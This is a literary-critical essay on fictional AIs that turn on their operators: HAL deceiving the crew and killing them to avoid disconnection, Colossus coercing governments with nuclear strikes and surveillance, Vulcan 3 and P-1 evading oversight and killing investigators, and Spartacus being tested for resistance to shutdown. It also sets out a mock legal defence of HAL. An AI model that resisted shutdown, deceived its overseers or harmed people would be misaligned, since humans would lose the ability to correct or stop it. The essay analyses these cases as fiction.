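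HAL's surrender of the hibernation controls is the clearest case of strategy in the novel. Bowman has been threatening to disconnect HAL. HAL gives him the controls because he expects Bowman to use them, which will keep Bowman busy in a part of the ship where he isn't wearing a suit. If Bowman had already put one on, HAL could not have killed him by opening the doors and would have needed another plan.

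Once Bowman has a suit, he goes to the room that contains HAL's circuits. LitCharts explains that he cannot turn HAL off completely because the ship depends on HAL's basic functions, so he removes the blocks that HAL thinks with, one at a time, and leaves the automatic systems running. HAL cannot attack Bowman there, so he talks to him. HAL remarks that something seems to have happened to the life-support system and asks what Bowman is doing. Then he speaks of his enthusiasm for the mission and protests that Bowman is destroying his mind. Bowman finds disconnecting HAL harder than he expected, since HAL is the only other conscious creature left in his universe, but he continues until HAL is reciting his first lessons.

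Even HAL's pleading is strategic in the sense used here, because he expects Bowman to go on removing blocks and hopes to persuade him to stop. He may also be frightened, and sincere about the mission.

### Inside HAL's mind

After HAL opens the airlocks and leaves Bowman choking, Clarke uses the next chapter to explain what HAL has been thinking. HAL exists only to carry out the mission. He was built to deal in truth, and concealing it gives him a sense of wrongness that in a human would be guilt. According to Shmoop's *Need to Know*, the planners kept the secret from Poole and Bowman because the two men would be talking to people on Earth, and their manner might have given it away. This reasoning means nothing to HAL. He is aware only of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth", which is slowly destroying him.

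HAL begins to make mistakes, although he would deny it. Mission Control monitors his performance over the radio link, which comes to seem like the voice of a conscience he can no longer fully obey. He tries to break the link, but would never admit this, even to himself.

Clarke writes that HAL might have learned to live with all this if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. HAL has never slept and does not know that a mind can wake up, so disconnection seems to him the same as death. Mission Control said it would be temporary, in a message HAL evidently heard, but the word may have meant little to him. He decides to defend himself with every weapon he has. He will remove the source of his frustrations "without rancor" but also without pity, and continue the mission alone.

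HAL acts without rancor, unlike Bierce's chess player, who seems to kill in a rage over a game he has already lost. HAL is concerned with what the crew will do next. He is also partly obeying his orders literally. He has been told to carry on by himself in the ultimate emergency, and the subroutine he quoted to Bowman takes effect when the crew are dead or incapacitated. The people who wrote these orders were presumably thinking of an accident or an illness, and they did not forbid HAL to cause the emergency himself.

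### When does HAL turn against the crew?

John Ower's 1974 essay *Manacle-Forged Minds* traces the killings to guilt. HAL feels guilty about deceiving the crew, and his guilt becomes attached to the radio link, which constantly monitors him and reminds him of the conflict. He tries to cut the link to relieve his guilt, but this requires telling Bowman and Poole outright lies, which hurts him more than keeping a secret. He kills Poole to hide what he has done to the antenna. He panics and tries to kill everyone else only later, when Bowman threatens to disconnect him.

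Much of the novel supports this account. HAL reports the first false fault before anyone has mentioned disconnection, so fear of it cannot explain how the trouble began. Ower also points to HAL's pauses, calling them electronic "flinches". HAL can test a circuit in ten seconds as thoroughly as a small army of inspectors, so he hardly needs extra time to decide whether anything is bothering him. The SparkNotes commentary similarly describes the "Er" with which HAL introduces the second fault as sheepish, though it also describes him as gloating when he says that the unit has failed "as I predicted".

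After disconnecting HAL, Bowman restores contact with Earth and hears Simonson's explanation, which LitCharts summarise as "unconscious guilt". One of the computers at Mission Control has developed the same psychosis, which suggests that the conflict alone can produce a breakdown. Bowman likes to think, though he cannot prove it, that HAL never meant to kill Poole. He supposes that HAL may only have been trying to destroy the evidence, since an AE-35 unit that still worked would have exposed the lie, and then panicked like a clumsy criminal. Bowman himself has twice nearly panicked in an emergency. In a passage LitCharts quote, he reflects that what could happen to a man could happen to HAL, and his bitterness towards the computer begins to fade.

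The rival reading is that HAL turns against the crew because they may disconnect him. LitCharts takes this view in its summary of the chapter told from HAL's side, saying that the conflict had damaged him but that he might have endured it without the threat of disconnection, which left him no way out. This closely follows the narration by Clarke, who, unlike Bowman, knows what HAL is thinking.

HAL faces more than one threat of disconnection. Mission Control first raises the possibility after Poole's first trip, then gives the order through Simonson, and Bowman threatens it again after Poole is dead. Shmoop takes Clarke to mean Bowman's threat. If so, the fear of disconnection explains why HAL opens the airlocks, but Poole's death needs another explanation, such as Ower's. If Clarke means the earlier messages, the same fear could also have made HAL cut the link and kill Poole. HAL's remark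 that Bowman has had disconnection in mind for some time shows that HAL was thinking about the danger before Bowman's ultimatum.

Ower's explanation of Poole's death also has a gap. Killing Poole would not hide the working unit for long, because Bowman could go outside and examine it himself, and the death would make him more suspicious. But a frightened machine might overlook this, and Ower does not claim that HAL was thinking clearly.

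The two readings differ more on HAL's motive than on whether he acted strategically. Whether he killed Poole to hide a lie or to avoid disconnection, he acted on a prediction about the crew. If he was hiding a lie, he predicted what Poole would find and how people would react. On either reading, HAL has turned against his operators by the time the pod moves, unless Bowman is right that he meant only to destroy the unit, in which case he was still trying to keep evidence from the crew.

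HAL probably starts treating his operators as threats earlier, when Simonson's voice fades. This is an odd place for the change because HAL won't admit to himself that he is trying to break the link. But he can pass the test for strategy without admitting it. He would probably have let Simonson finish if Simonson had been congratulating him on an excellent prediction. A person can likewise arrange to miss an unpleasant appointment while sincerely believing that the trains were to blame.

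### The film's silence

Stanley Kubrick's film, also from 1968, has no equivalent of the chapter inside HAL's mind. Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020) lists HAL's decision to start killing the crew among the questions the film left viewers with.

HAL explains himself when Bowman is outside in a pod, asking to come back in. He says he knows Bowman and Poole were planning to disconnect him and that he cannot allow it. The two men make that plan before Poole's death, when they shut themselves in a pod to discuss the faulty prediction. They agree to disconnect HAL if the old AE-35 unit works when they put it back. HAL finds out what they said and kills Poole when he goes out to replace the unit, so guilt isn't needed to explain the first killing in the film.

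The film doesn't explain why HAL predicts a fault that doesn't exist. Just before the prediction, he tells Bowman that he can't rid himself of the suspicion that there are "extremely odd things about this mission". Bowman guesses that this is part of a psychological report on the crew. HAL agrees, and almost immediately announces the fault. He may have been trying to find out what Bowman knew, the strain of the secret may have confused him, or he may have made an error. According to Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)*, HAL's whole identity rests on the belief that he cannot make mistakes, which would give him a reason to defend even an innocent one. A recorded briefing near the end reveals that HAL knew the real purpose of the mission, but nobody in the film connects this with the killings.

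In an author's note to *2010*, Clarke says that he and Kubrick developed the novel and film of *2001* together, with ideas passing in both directions, and that he sometimes revised the book after watching footage based on an earlier version of the story. The novel may therefore not explain what happens in the film, since the same events can have a different explanation in each, or none.

### The earlier drafts and the sequel

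Clarke published material from the abandoned versions in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972). The machine began as a mobile robot called Socrates, then became Athena, a ship's computer with a woman's voice, and finally HAL. In a diary entry for October 1965, Clarke records that Kubrick has decided to kill off the whole crew except Bowman. Clarke thinks this drastic but right, because Odysseus was also the sole survivor. The entry is about the plot of the voyage and does not give the computer a motive. Kubrick seems to have chosen the deaths for the sake of the story, independently of HAL's motive.

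In *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, Clarke uses as an epigraph HAL's announcement at Poole's birthday party, "Sorry to interrupt the festivities, but we have a problem." Next to it he puts Jack Swigert's famous report of a problem aboard Apollo 13, whose command module was called Odyssey. Swigert made his report after an oxygen tank exploded, whereas the fault HAL reported did not exist.

In *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), a second expedition reaches Discovery and reactivates HAL. Dr. Chandra, the scientist who knows him best, works out what went wrong, and Heywood Floyd, another member of the expedition, sends the explanation home in a secret report. The planners had told HAL everything about the mission, in case he had to finish it alone, but had forbidden him to tell Bowman and Poole. This conflicted with his purpose, which was to process information accurately, without distortion or concealment.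 He became trapped in what Chandra calls a Hofstadter-Möbius loop, a fictional condition of computers that pursue goals on their own. He grew paranoid about the people monitoring him from Earth and lied to the crew that the antenna had a fault. Floyd guesses that HAL then decided that eliminating the crew was the only way out.

This explanation makes HAL much less of a strategist. In the first novel, HAL might have managed the conflict, but the danger of disconnection pushed him into killing. In Floyd's report, he kills mainly because of his contradictory orders, and the fear of disconnection hardly matters. A planner could have prevented the disaster by letting HAL tell the truth, just as a better order would have stopped a machine that took its orders literally.

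The sequel still presents HAL's actions as deliberate, however. Floyd says that HAL *decided* to eliminate the crew. A fault can give a machine a mad purpose, which the machine can then pursue by predicting what people will do. The expedition understands this, so while Chandra is restoring HAL, some of his colleagues secretly attach a remote-controlled cutter to HAL's power cable. It would let Floyd disconnect HAL instantly, and they make sure HAL does not hear about it.

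### HAL in court

If HAL planned the killings, he might also be guilty of them. Dennett and Stork discuss both the murders HAL commits and Bowman's supposed murder of HAL. In his introduction, Stork asks whether it would be ethical to disconnect a talking care robot at the bedside of a lonely old person. Dennett takes HAL's side and considers how a lawyer might defend him.

Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, meaning that the killer acted with a culpable purpose, belief or negligence. It does not require any feeling. Dennett gives the example of Mr. Spock from *Star Trek*, whose lack of emotion would not excuse him if he killed someone. By the same argument, HAL cannot defend himself by saying that he acted without rancor.

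HAL also comes much closer to moral responsibility than Deep Blue, which can have no intentions beyond the chessboard. When he says that he can't rid himself of a suspicion, he has noticed his own thought and wishes it would go away. Dennett argues that a responsible agent would also need some understanding of human life. Typing in all that knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. Dennett thinks the practical way would be to build a robot with a body, let it grow up among people, and afterwards copy its mind into a ship. A team at MIT was at the time hoping to raise a robot called Cog among people. Clarke gives HAL no body and only a few weeks of "electronic childhood".

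HAL's lawyer could argue that he was insane. HAL may have states enough like emotions that he could suffer something like an emotional breakdown. A blown fuse or the gradual strain of the mission could have caused it. In either case, a court might find that he had diminished responsibility, as with a person.

Brainwashing is another possible defence, since Clarke says that HAL was "trained for his mission". All education shapes people's minds, so a lawyer needs a way to distinguish training from indoctrination. Dennett asks whether the agent can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign that HAL can't is that he has made a mistake, which computers of his model are supposed never to do.

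Dennett regards the claim that HAL is incapable of error as the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut for problems with too many possibilities to check. A chess program may save a lot of time by ignoring moves that look hopeless, but occasionally one of them is the best move. A computer that relies on such shortcuts can be extremely reliable, but it must sometimes be wrong. To call it both heuristic and incapable of error is almost a contradiction, and Dennett thinks only the qualification "by any practical definition of the words" saves the claim. He quotes Alan Turing, who pointed out in 1946 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996) reports that Clarke wrote the foreword to *HAL's Legacy*, the anthology for which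 Dennett wrote the essay.

The objection makes the crisis aboard Discovery look avoidable. HAL insists that he cannot make mistakes, but a computer that expected to be wrong occasionally could have admitted its error about the AE-35 unit as soon as tests found no fault in it.

The last defence is duress, which, unlike the other two, excuses people because they were thinking clearly and had an overwhelmingly good reason for what they did, as when somebody kills in self-defence. Dennett says that what Bowman did to HAL is better called assault than murder, because he removed the memory blocks without smashing them and left HAL in something like an indefinite coma. Killing four people is an extreme way to prevent an assault, but HAL thought he was going to die. If he could not understand the difference between such a coma and death, his ignorance might be excusable, and his trainers might deserve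 the blame for not explaining it. Ower makes the same complaint about HAL's designers.

Whether HAL could plead duress depends partly on when he turned against the crew, which is disputed. If he killed Poole to hide a lie, as Ower thinks, duress is no defence for that killing. Duress is even harder to argue for the killing of the three hibernating men, who had not threatened anyone. HAL could say only that they might have helped Bowman once they woke up. A lawyer who pleads duress also has to present HAL as rational, which makes it awkward to plead insanity for the same act.

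Dennett's final argument for the jury does not depend on HAL's fear of death. HAL may have believed that disconnecting him would endanger the mission, and a person who had devoted his life to such a mission might have made the same choice. Dennett admits that we can't be sure what grounds HAL had for this belief. In the novel, those grounds are weak at first, because Mission Control has told the ship that control from Earth would be perfectly satisfactory at this stage. They become much stronger after the antenna stops pointing at Earth.

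## Colossus: threats, reprisals and surveillance

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer inside the Rocky Mountains controls the nuclear missiles of a future United States of North America. Nobody can get near it, whereas Bowman can disconnect HAL by walking into the room that holds its circuits. Colossus's makers gave up the power to interfere with it, and most of the plot concerns their attempts to get that power back. Jones, a British writer, later wrote two sequels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* entry calls the first book the best of the three.

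### A machine that nobody can call off

In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks (2019) reprints, Charles Forbin tells the President that Colossus is ready. Forbin has worked on it for twelve years and has begun to worry about side effects. He reminds the President of an insecticide that killed every insect that ate the red mite, so the mites thrived until the Army had to burn them off with flame-throwers. The President says they solved that problem. Forbin agrees, but points out that they could withdraw the insecticide, whereas this time "the whole point is the Project's unstoppability."

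The President, who wants to be rid of the responsibility for millions of lives, orders Forbin to activate Colossus. The engineers have already let Colossus run the last safety check on itself, because research showed it would do this better than they could. It spent three days and nights examining its own workings and was satisfied about an hour before the meeting.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, had explained why a government might want a weapon it could not call off. Once enemy missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody, so a president might decide against it. An enemy who expects him to hesitate may risk an attack. A *credible threat* is one the other side believes, and Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is largely about how to make threats credible.

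Schelling's answer was *commitment*, which means giving up the freedom to do anything else. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to persuade the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying more would leave him worse off than not buying, and the seller can see this. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory that he had not read. He realised that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

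Colossus binds the Americans because it will answer a Soviet attack whatever the President feels on the day. The President understands that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it, so he plans to declassify the whole project at once and give the world's press the diagrams and photographs.

Schelling also discussed bargaining through an agent. One kind of agent has instructions that nobody can easily change. Another kind has interests of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The Americans think they have built the first kind, but Colossus also turns out to have interests of its own, and by the time they find out, they cannot shut it down.

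### The link and the missiles

Colossus sends its messages by teletype, and its actions are the best evidence of what it expects people to do. The middle column of this table is therefore inferred from the novel's events.

| What people do | What Colossus seems to expect | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans seal Colossus in and give it their missiles. | A Soviet attack is possible. It has no evident expectations about its operators. | It reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. |
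| The Soviets reveal their machine, Guardian. | Both governments may agree to a link. | It asks to communicate with Guardian, which makes the same request. |
| The two leaders cut the link and refuse to restore it. | They will give in before missiles land. | Each machine fires at the other's country, and neither will intercept until the link is back. |
| The leaders give in, but Forbin and Guardian's designer, Kupri, plan resistance. | The people who built the machines are the likeliest to find a way to stop them. | The machines tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington, watch Forbin constantly and have Kupri killed. |
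| Technicians secretly disable warheads during maintenance. | People will try again unless failure costs them a great deal. | Colossus detonates a tampered warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles. |

Forbin is surprised that Colossus can ask for anything, but he agrees to the link because it seems compatible with defending the country. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories that no human has reached, too fast for either side to follow. The leaders fear that the machines are also sharing military secrets. The two governments, which built the machines to defend against each other, then agree to disconnect them.

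Colossus turns against its operators at this point. It demands that they restore the link and fires only after they refuse. When they submit, the machines destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. Colossus would have had no reason to fire if it had expected the leaders to reconnect it on request. Readers can therefore tell when it turns much more exactly than they can with HAL, whose turn they must infer from a pause or a suspicious fault in an antenna.

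The Americans built Colossus for *deterrence*, which uses a threat to stop somebody from doing something. The missile exchange is *compellence*, which uses a threat to make somebody act. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that the same conditional threats can serve either purpose. Deterrence can wait for the other side to move, but compellence often needs a deadline, and a missile already in flight sets a very clear one. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter published in the same year as Jones's novel, Schelling observed that a compelling threat may require the punishment to start first and stop when the other side complies.

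There is also little doubt that the machines are serious. A president who threatened to let a missile fall on Texas over a broken telephone line would probably be bluffing, since Texas is part of his own country. Schelling noted that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it, as long as the other side believes it. Pedestrians cross busy streets against the lights and rely on trucks to stop, though a collision would hurt them far more than the drivers. Carrying out the threat would not hurt Colossus, which has no family in Texas and is protected by a mountain.

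The President could still have defied Colossus if someone else had been able to shoot down the missiles, but he had given it control of the country's defences as well as its weapons. His chief aide, Prytzkammer, dies of fright during the crisis.

Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) changes the outcome of the novel's missile strikes. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus* entry, the American missile reaches its target and only the Soviet one is stopped. Schelling pointed out that the threat "stop or I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In the novel, the machines call off both strikes once they have what they want, which teaches the leaders that obeying can stop an attack, while the film's leaders learn that they should obey sooner.

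### Control without extermination

Colossus depends on people more than HAL does. HAL kills four of the five men aboard his ship because he expects to carry on alone. People service Colossus's missiles, and it soon orders Forbin, its designer, to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and evicts the island's residents. It keeps Forbin alive to do this work, whereas Čapek's Robots killed the only people who could make more Robots.

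A threat also costs very little when it succeeds, because nobody has to carry it out. Colossus needs only to make resistance look like a bad bet. Suppose conspirators have a probability *p* of stopping the machine, which they value at *V*, and that failure will cost them *C* in reprisals. If they simply weigh gains against losses, they should go ahead only when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If the operators have a one in ten chance of stopping Colossus, an attempt is worthwhile only if success is worth more than nine times what they would lose by failing. Colossus can discourage them further by making the reprisals worse or success less likely. If better surveillance cuts their chances to one in twenty, success must be worth more than nineteen times that loss, compared with eighteen times if Colossus had doubled the reprisals instead. Surveillance can therefore partly replace missile strikes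 as a deterrent, and Colossus puts cameras and microphones all around Forbin.

*The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes Forbin as being under virtual house arrest and serving as the machine's spokesman. Forbin finds one gap in the surveillance. He tells Colossus that humans need regular sexual activity, which it does not understand, and it allows visits from his colleague Cleo Markham. She carries messages between him and the people trying to sabotage the machine. The novelist William Hertling admires the computer's "total panopticon awareness" but fairly complains that Jones could think of no other way for two scientists to talk than to make the woman the man's assistant and have her sleep with him.

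Forbin and Kupri cannot attack Colossus, so they plan to secretly disable the warheads it uses to threaten people. Missiles need routine maintenance, and technicians can disable a warhead on each visit. If they go on long enough without Colossus noticing, it will be making threats it can't carry out, and the people who know this can safely disobey. But the plan needs years of secrecy, and discovery would be disastrous unless nearly all the warheads were already useless.

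Guardian has Soviet agents execute Kupri and cut off his head. The charge is "anti-machine activities", though the machines also regard him and other Guardian scientists as redundant. Killing him for plotting would be strategic, but if they killed him only because he was redundant, they might have done so even if he had been loyal. Jones allows for both motives, and the machines could have acted on both.

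Colossus then finds the tampering. It detonates one of the altered warheads in its silo and punishes the Americans by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Forbin, in anguish, asks it to kill him. Threatening his life would be useless at that moment, but Colossus can still threaten every other city. It lets him live and tells him that he and the rest of humanity will in time come to respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!", and Jones ends the book by repeating the word with a question mark.

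In an essay about sentient computers in books and films, John Menick counts Colossus among the examples of a pattern he calls "first deceive, then eliminate", though the pattern fits HAL better. Colossus announces that it has found another machine, asks to be linked to it, and says what will happen if the request is refused. It kills people who work against it, but it governs everyone else. It has good reason to be frank, since people can't obey a threat they haven't heard. HAL has to hide his intentions because Bowman can reach him and disconnect him. The film of Colossus supports Menick a little more, because in it Colossus reveals that it had known about the sabotage for some time and had let it continue.

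### Whether Colossus only follows its orders

Colossus arguably never turns against anybody. Its makers wanted a machine that would prevent nuclear war and that nobody could stop. Linking the two arsenals makes a war between their owners almost impossible unless someone cuts the link. When people try to cut it, or to disable the warheads, Colossus prevents them, as its makers designed it to. In the film it makes roughly this argument to the world, saying that it was built to prevent war and has done so.

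The President who wants to stop Colossus had earlier ordered that it be made unstoppable. Ulysses gave his sailors a similar order when he had them tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release, so refusing to untie him was not mutiny. Colossus might likewise claim to be following the President's earlier and calmer instructions.

A sensible defence computer could not trust its own staff either. Jack Fisher, one of the senior scientists in the Colossus programming office, is a Soviet spy. If Fisher tampered with a warhead for Moscow, the President would want Colossus to stop him. Nobody told Colossus to make an exception for an American technician who does the same thing to save the world from Colossus.

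The case that Colossus obeys its order depends on describing that order broadly. Dellinger describes it more narrowly, saying that Forbin built Colossus to react automatically to nuclear aggression against the United States of North America. On that description, the machine disobeys as soon as it fires without having been attacked. It then declines to shoot down a missile heading for Texas, a plain failure to defend the country. Colossus counts as obedient only if it was serving some larger purpose, such as peace between all nations, and was willing to sacrifice the country it was supposed to defend.

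The destruction of Los Angeles is even harder to excuse. Colossus has already found the sabotage and destroyed the tampered warhead before it launches the missile. Burning the city does not repair the other warheads, and most of the people there had presumably never heard of the plot. The strike makes sense as a warning to anyone who might try again. Colossus could reply that deterrence always worked this way. It learned the practice from its makers, who had intended to kill Soviet civilians for the decisions of the Soviet government.

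That reply explains the method but not all of Colossus's ambitions, since it also wants to improve humanity and claims control of the whole world. These aims could be defended on the grounds that a wiser machine and better-behaved people would make war less likely, but the same argument would justify almost anything, including the ban on art later in the trilogy, and the order would then barely limit what Colossus could do. Ulysses also asked to be tied up only until the ship had passed the Sirens, whereas the President set no date for the Americans to get their missiles back.

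Colossus turns against its operators, as Sheckley's watchbirds did, even if it never abandons its original purpose. It fires, waits and punishes according to what it expects the operators to do. Kirkus Reviews (1967) described the two computers as capable of "free thought...and threats". The threats don't require much free thought, because the designers had already armed Colossus with missiles, protected it from interference and built it to retaliate, so it only had to recognize that its operators could be opponents too.

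### The sequels

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years later, with Colossus's prediction apparently fulfilled. In the extract on BingeBooks, Forbin is Director of Staff to the machine and now thinks of it as his Master. No locals remain on the Isle of Wight. The publisher Hachette's page for the novel describes a world with constant surveillance and no art, in which a Sect worships Colossus as a god and hunts for traitors. Human volunteers therefore do some of Colossus's surveillance.

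Colossus also seems to rule more cruelly than before. According to Dellinger, it runs experiments to study human emotion, including one to see whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does. These experiments have little to do with preventing war, unless Colossus hopes that understanding people will help it control them.

Cleo, now Forbin's wife, leads the resistance with another colleague, Ted Blake. Forbin joins them after Colossus imprisons her. They succeed by following instructions radioed from Mars, whose inhabitants say they fear Colossus will extend its power to their planet. Only after stripping Colossus of its memory do the conspirators learn that it had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it. The Martians are already on their way. Jones makes the people's one successful act of resistance look like a terrible mistake, although they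 might have had a better reason to keep Colossus if it had told them about the danger.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of its people. Forbin holds the world government together by bluff, which suggests that fear of Colossus can outlast it for a while. According to Hachette's page for the novel, only one entity on Earth can stop the invaders. Blake's group secretly reactivates Colossus and gives it enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world if the Martians won't back down. Humanity once again depends on a threat that would be suicidal to carry out.

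Colossus calculates that the Sun will one day swallow Earth but spare Mars, and that people will then need Mars as a refuge, so it decides to let the Martians take Earth's oxygen. Forbin destroys their collecting machine with an old warship but dies in the attack. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a much slower way to supply the oxygen, which spares human life on Earth. Dellinger reports that Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people know enough to guard themselves. This is a far kinder judgement of Colossus than the first novel supports, but the settlement comes only after Forbin has disobeyed Colossus again.

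## How a fictional machine finds out that people can stop it

Colossus's designers built it to think about enemies, so it soon counts its own operators among them. HAL talks to his crew every day. But a machine that manages traffic or factories may not know at first that people exist, let alone that they can switch it off. It has to learn this before it can plan against them, and the discovery is a large part of the plot in three novels published between 1960 and 1979.

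A gardener who keeps losing lettuces has a similar problem. She notices that they are disappearing, then finds that they always go at night from the row beside a gap in the hedge, so she blocks the gap. If rabbits were taking the lettuces, that may be enough. If a neighbour was taking them, he will see the blocked gap and bring a ladder, so she has to think about what he wants and how he will respond to her defences.

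A machine can do plenty of harm while it still thinks it is dealing with rabbits.

### A gap in the data

In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), a world government called Unity follows the decisions of a computer, Vulcan 3. After an atomic war, seventy nations decided that people could not be trusted to run their own affairs. By 2029 a rebel movement, the Healers, wants to destroy the computer and hand power back to people. Vulcan 3 sits deep underground and relies on Unity's Managing Director, Jason Dill, for information. Dill tells it nothing about the Healers, on the advice of an older computer, Vulcan 2, which fears that Vulcan 3 would order a mass execution.

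In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Dill is responsible for the computer's silence about the Healers. But the back cover of the 1976 Arrow edition says that the computer ignores all questions about them, and that this makes William Barris, Unity's director for North America, suspicious.

Dill's plan assumes that Vulcan 3 cannot act against people it has never heard of, but a movement that size affects many things the computer does hear about. Cutting every report of a railway strike from the newspapers would still leave the stories about empty shops. *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick’s Vulcan’s Hammer* (Kanjing He, 2025) quotes the passage in which Vulcan 3 works out the conflicts of its time from "general historic principles". The computer concludes that an opposition exists and will threaten it unless stopped. Dill breaks into a sweat when he realises that Vulcan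 3 has worked this out.

Dill's censorship also gives Vulcan 3 a clue, because if a rebellion is under way but missing from the records, somebody with access to them is probably leaving it out. Vulcan 3 stops depending on that person and builds flying "hammers", which it describes as mobile units for collecting data and later rewires as weapons. It would have had much less reason to build them if it had expected Dill to report honestly. At a meeting in Geneva, Dill faces a charge of treason for withholding information from the computer, and he dies in the fighting that breaks out.

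Vulcan 3 has detected a hidden opponent from missing information, and the human characters have to make a similar deduction about Vulcan 3. Unity and the Healers are already fighting each other when officials die and strange flying weapons appear. These unexplained attacks make it clear that there is a third player, as Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan’s Hammer by Philip K. Dick* puts it.

Vulcan 2 was the first to see the danger. It deduced that Vulcan 3 would develop something close to a living thing's survival drive, and it started the Healers to oppose Vulcan 3. This makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling, since without the Healers Vulcan 3 would have had no such movement to detect and Dill would have had no secret to keep. Vulcan 2 also had its own motive, because Vulcan 3 was about to replace it. Dick expanded the book from a 1956 magazine story when he needed money, and his biographer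 Lawrence Sutin ranks it among his two worst science fiction novels. The book is still built on a good idea, which is that people who hide something from a clever machine have to worry about what it will infer from the missing information.

### A program told to hide

Vulcan 3 infers that it has a hidden enemy. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the programmer teaches his creation to avoid detection long before it understands why that matters.

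Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reads a magazine article about matchboxes that learn to play noughts and crosses. Each box holds beads that stand for possible moves. After a lost game, the owner removes beads for the moves that led to the loss, so the boxes gradually stop making them. Gregory applies the idea to breaking into computers. His program follows telephone links to other machines, tries to get in, records what failed and adjusts its next attempt. When it gets into a machine, it installs a copy of itself with everything it has learned.

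The university detects the program and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers and adds features to help it escape notice, mainly so he won't get thrown off those too. When it starts spreading, he gets scared and sends a second program to kill it. The first program stops answering him, and he assumes it is dead.

Gregory has overlooked the fairly obvious fact that a dead program and one that is good at hiding look the same from a terminal. The program, P-1, may not have understood that he was trying to destroy it. He had told it to avoid detection, so at this point its silence could be literal obedience.

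P-1 keeps growing through the telephone system and learns that power failures and people can both stop it. To protect itself from power failures, it wants to get into Pi-Delta, a secret government installation that can run for long periods without outside help. People are harder to deal with because they keep looking for it, but P-1 also needs them, since Pi-Delta's security is too good for it to take control without human help.

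Three years after the supposed killing, the program contacts Gregory at work. It now occupies nearly every computer in the United States, about 20,000 machines with a combined 5,800 megabytes of memory. It explains that its instructions to look for more resources and avoid detection were close enough to hunger and fear for a mind to develop from them.

A Navy investigator named Burke then traces the intrusion at Pi-Delta to Gregory and threatens him with prison. P-1 has compiled a personality profile of everyone it deals with, and it concludes from Burke's that he is dangerous. To kill him, it alters a flight controller's screen, expecting the controller to believe the display. The controller gives bad instructions, and Burke's plane crashes. P-1 would presumably have left the screen alone if the profile had described a man who was likely to lose interest.

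P-1 is less calculating at the end. When soldiers attack the installation, it first resists with explosives it has planted around the building, then lets its human friends persuade it to stop so that nobody else will die. The soldiers start placing charges in the computer room and kill Gregory when he tries to prevent it. P-1 is upset and blows up the whole building. Killing the soldiers can't bring Gregory back, and nothing suggests P-1 was thinking about what they would do next.

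Months later, Gregory's widow, Linda, types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo. As she turns to leave, the terminal prints the Pig Latin for "cool it". P-1 is still avoiding detection, as Gregory taught it to, but it now knows who it is hiding from and trusts at least one person with the secret.

### From an accident on the Moon to Janus

Ryan covers P-1's education fairly quickly. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a team of scientists plans a machine's education in advance and argues about how far it will get.

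In the middle of the twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN manages much of civilisation. Parts of it have new routines, called HESPER, that let it teach itself. On the Moon, a survey crew wants to remove a ridge that is blocking an engineering project, and asks the system what it has available. The crew expects something like earth-moving machinery. But the system also controls a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that throws lunar rock into space, and uses it to bombard the ridge, nearly killing the crew, who are still nearby.

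The system causes the accident by following its instructions literally. It is not hostile to the surveyors and would have bombarded an empty landscape in the same way. According to a summary on Daily Kos, the authorities are alarmed because nobody predicted the accident, so nobody can say what else the new routines might do. They can remove HESPER, give up on more advanced systems, or look for something better.

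Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who helped develop the technology, has been working on common sense. His laboratory runs a simulated character named Hector in a simulated house. In one scene Hector tries to fry an egg, and his difficulties show how many unstated rules people follow. A system with Hector's training might have known better than to drop rocks near a survey crew. But a system that understands the world well enough to protect people from its own mistakes might also understand where its power comes from and who can cut it off. Training that could have prevented the accident on the Moon could therefore also produce a machine that resists its operators.

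Dyer proposes testing the new kind of computer on a space station, as biologists had done with research too dangerous to do on Earth. The government gives him Janus, a nearly finished orbital town with its own factories. The computer that runs it is named Spartacus, after the leader of a Roman slave revolt. It has drones to repair and upgrade its hardware, and the factories can make whatever parts it needs. Its designers also give it a drive to survive. The plan is to attack it and see whether people can still switch it off.

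### What Spartacus has to work out

In a chapter available from Baen Books, Melvin Krantz explains the test to the staff of General Mark Linsay, the military commander. The computer's higher functions depend on a few important nodes, called Super-Primaries, spread around the station. Shutting them down would leave the basic systems running, much as Bowman leaves the ship running when he removes HAL's memory blocks. Krantz compares the shutdown to putting a person to sleep.

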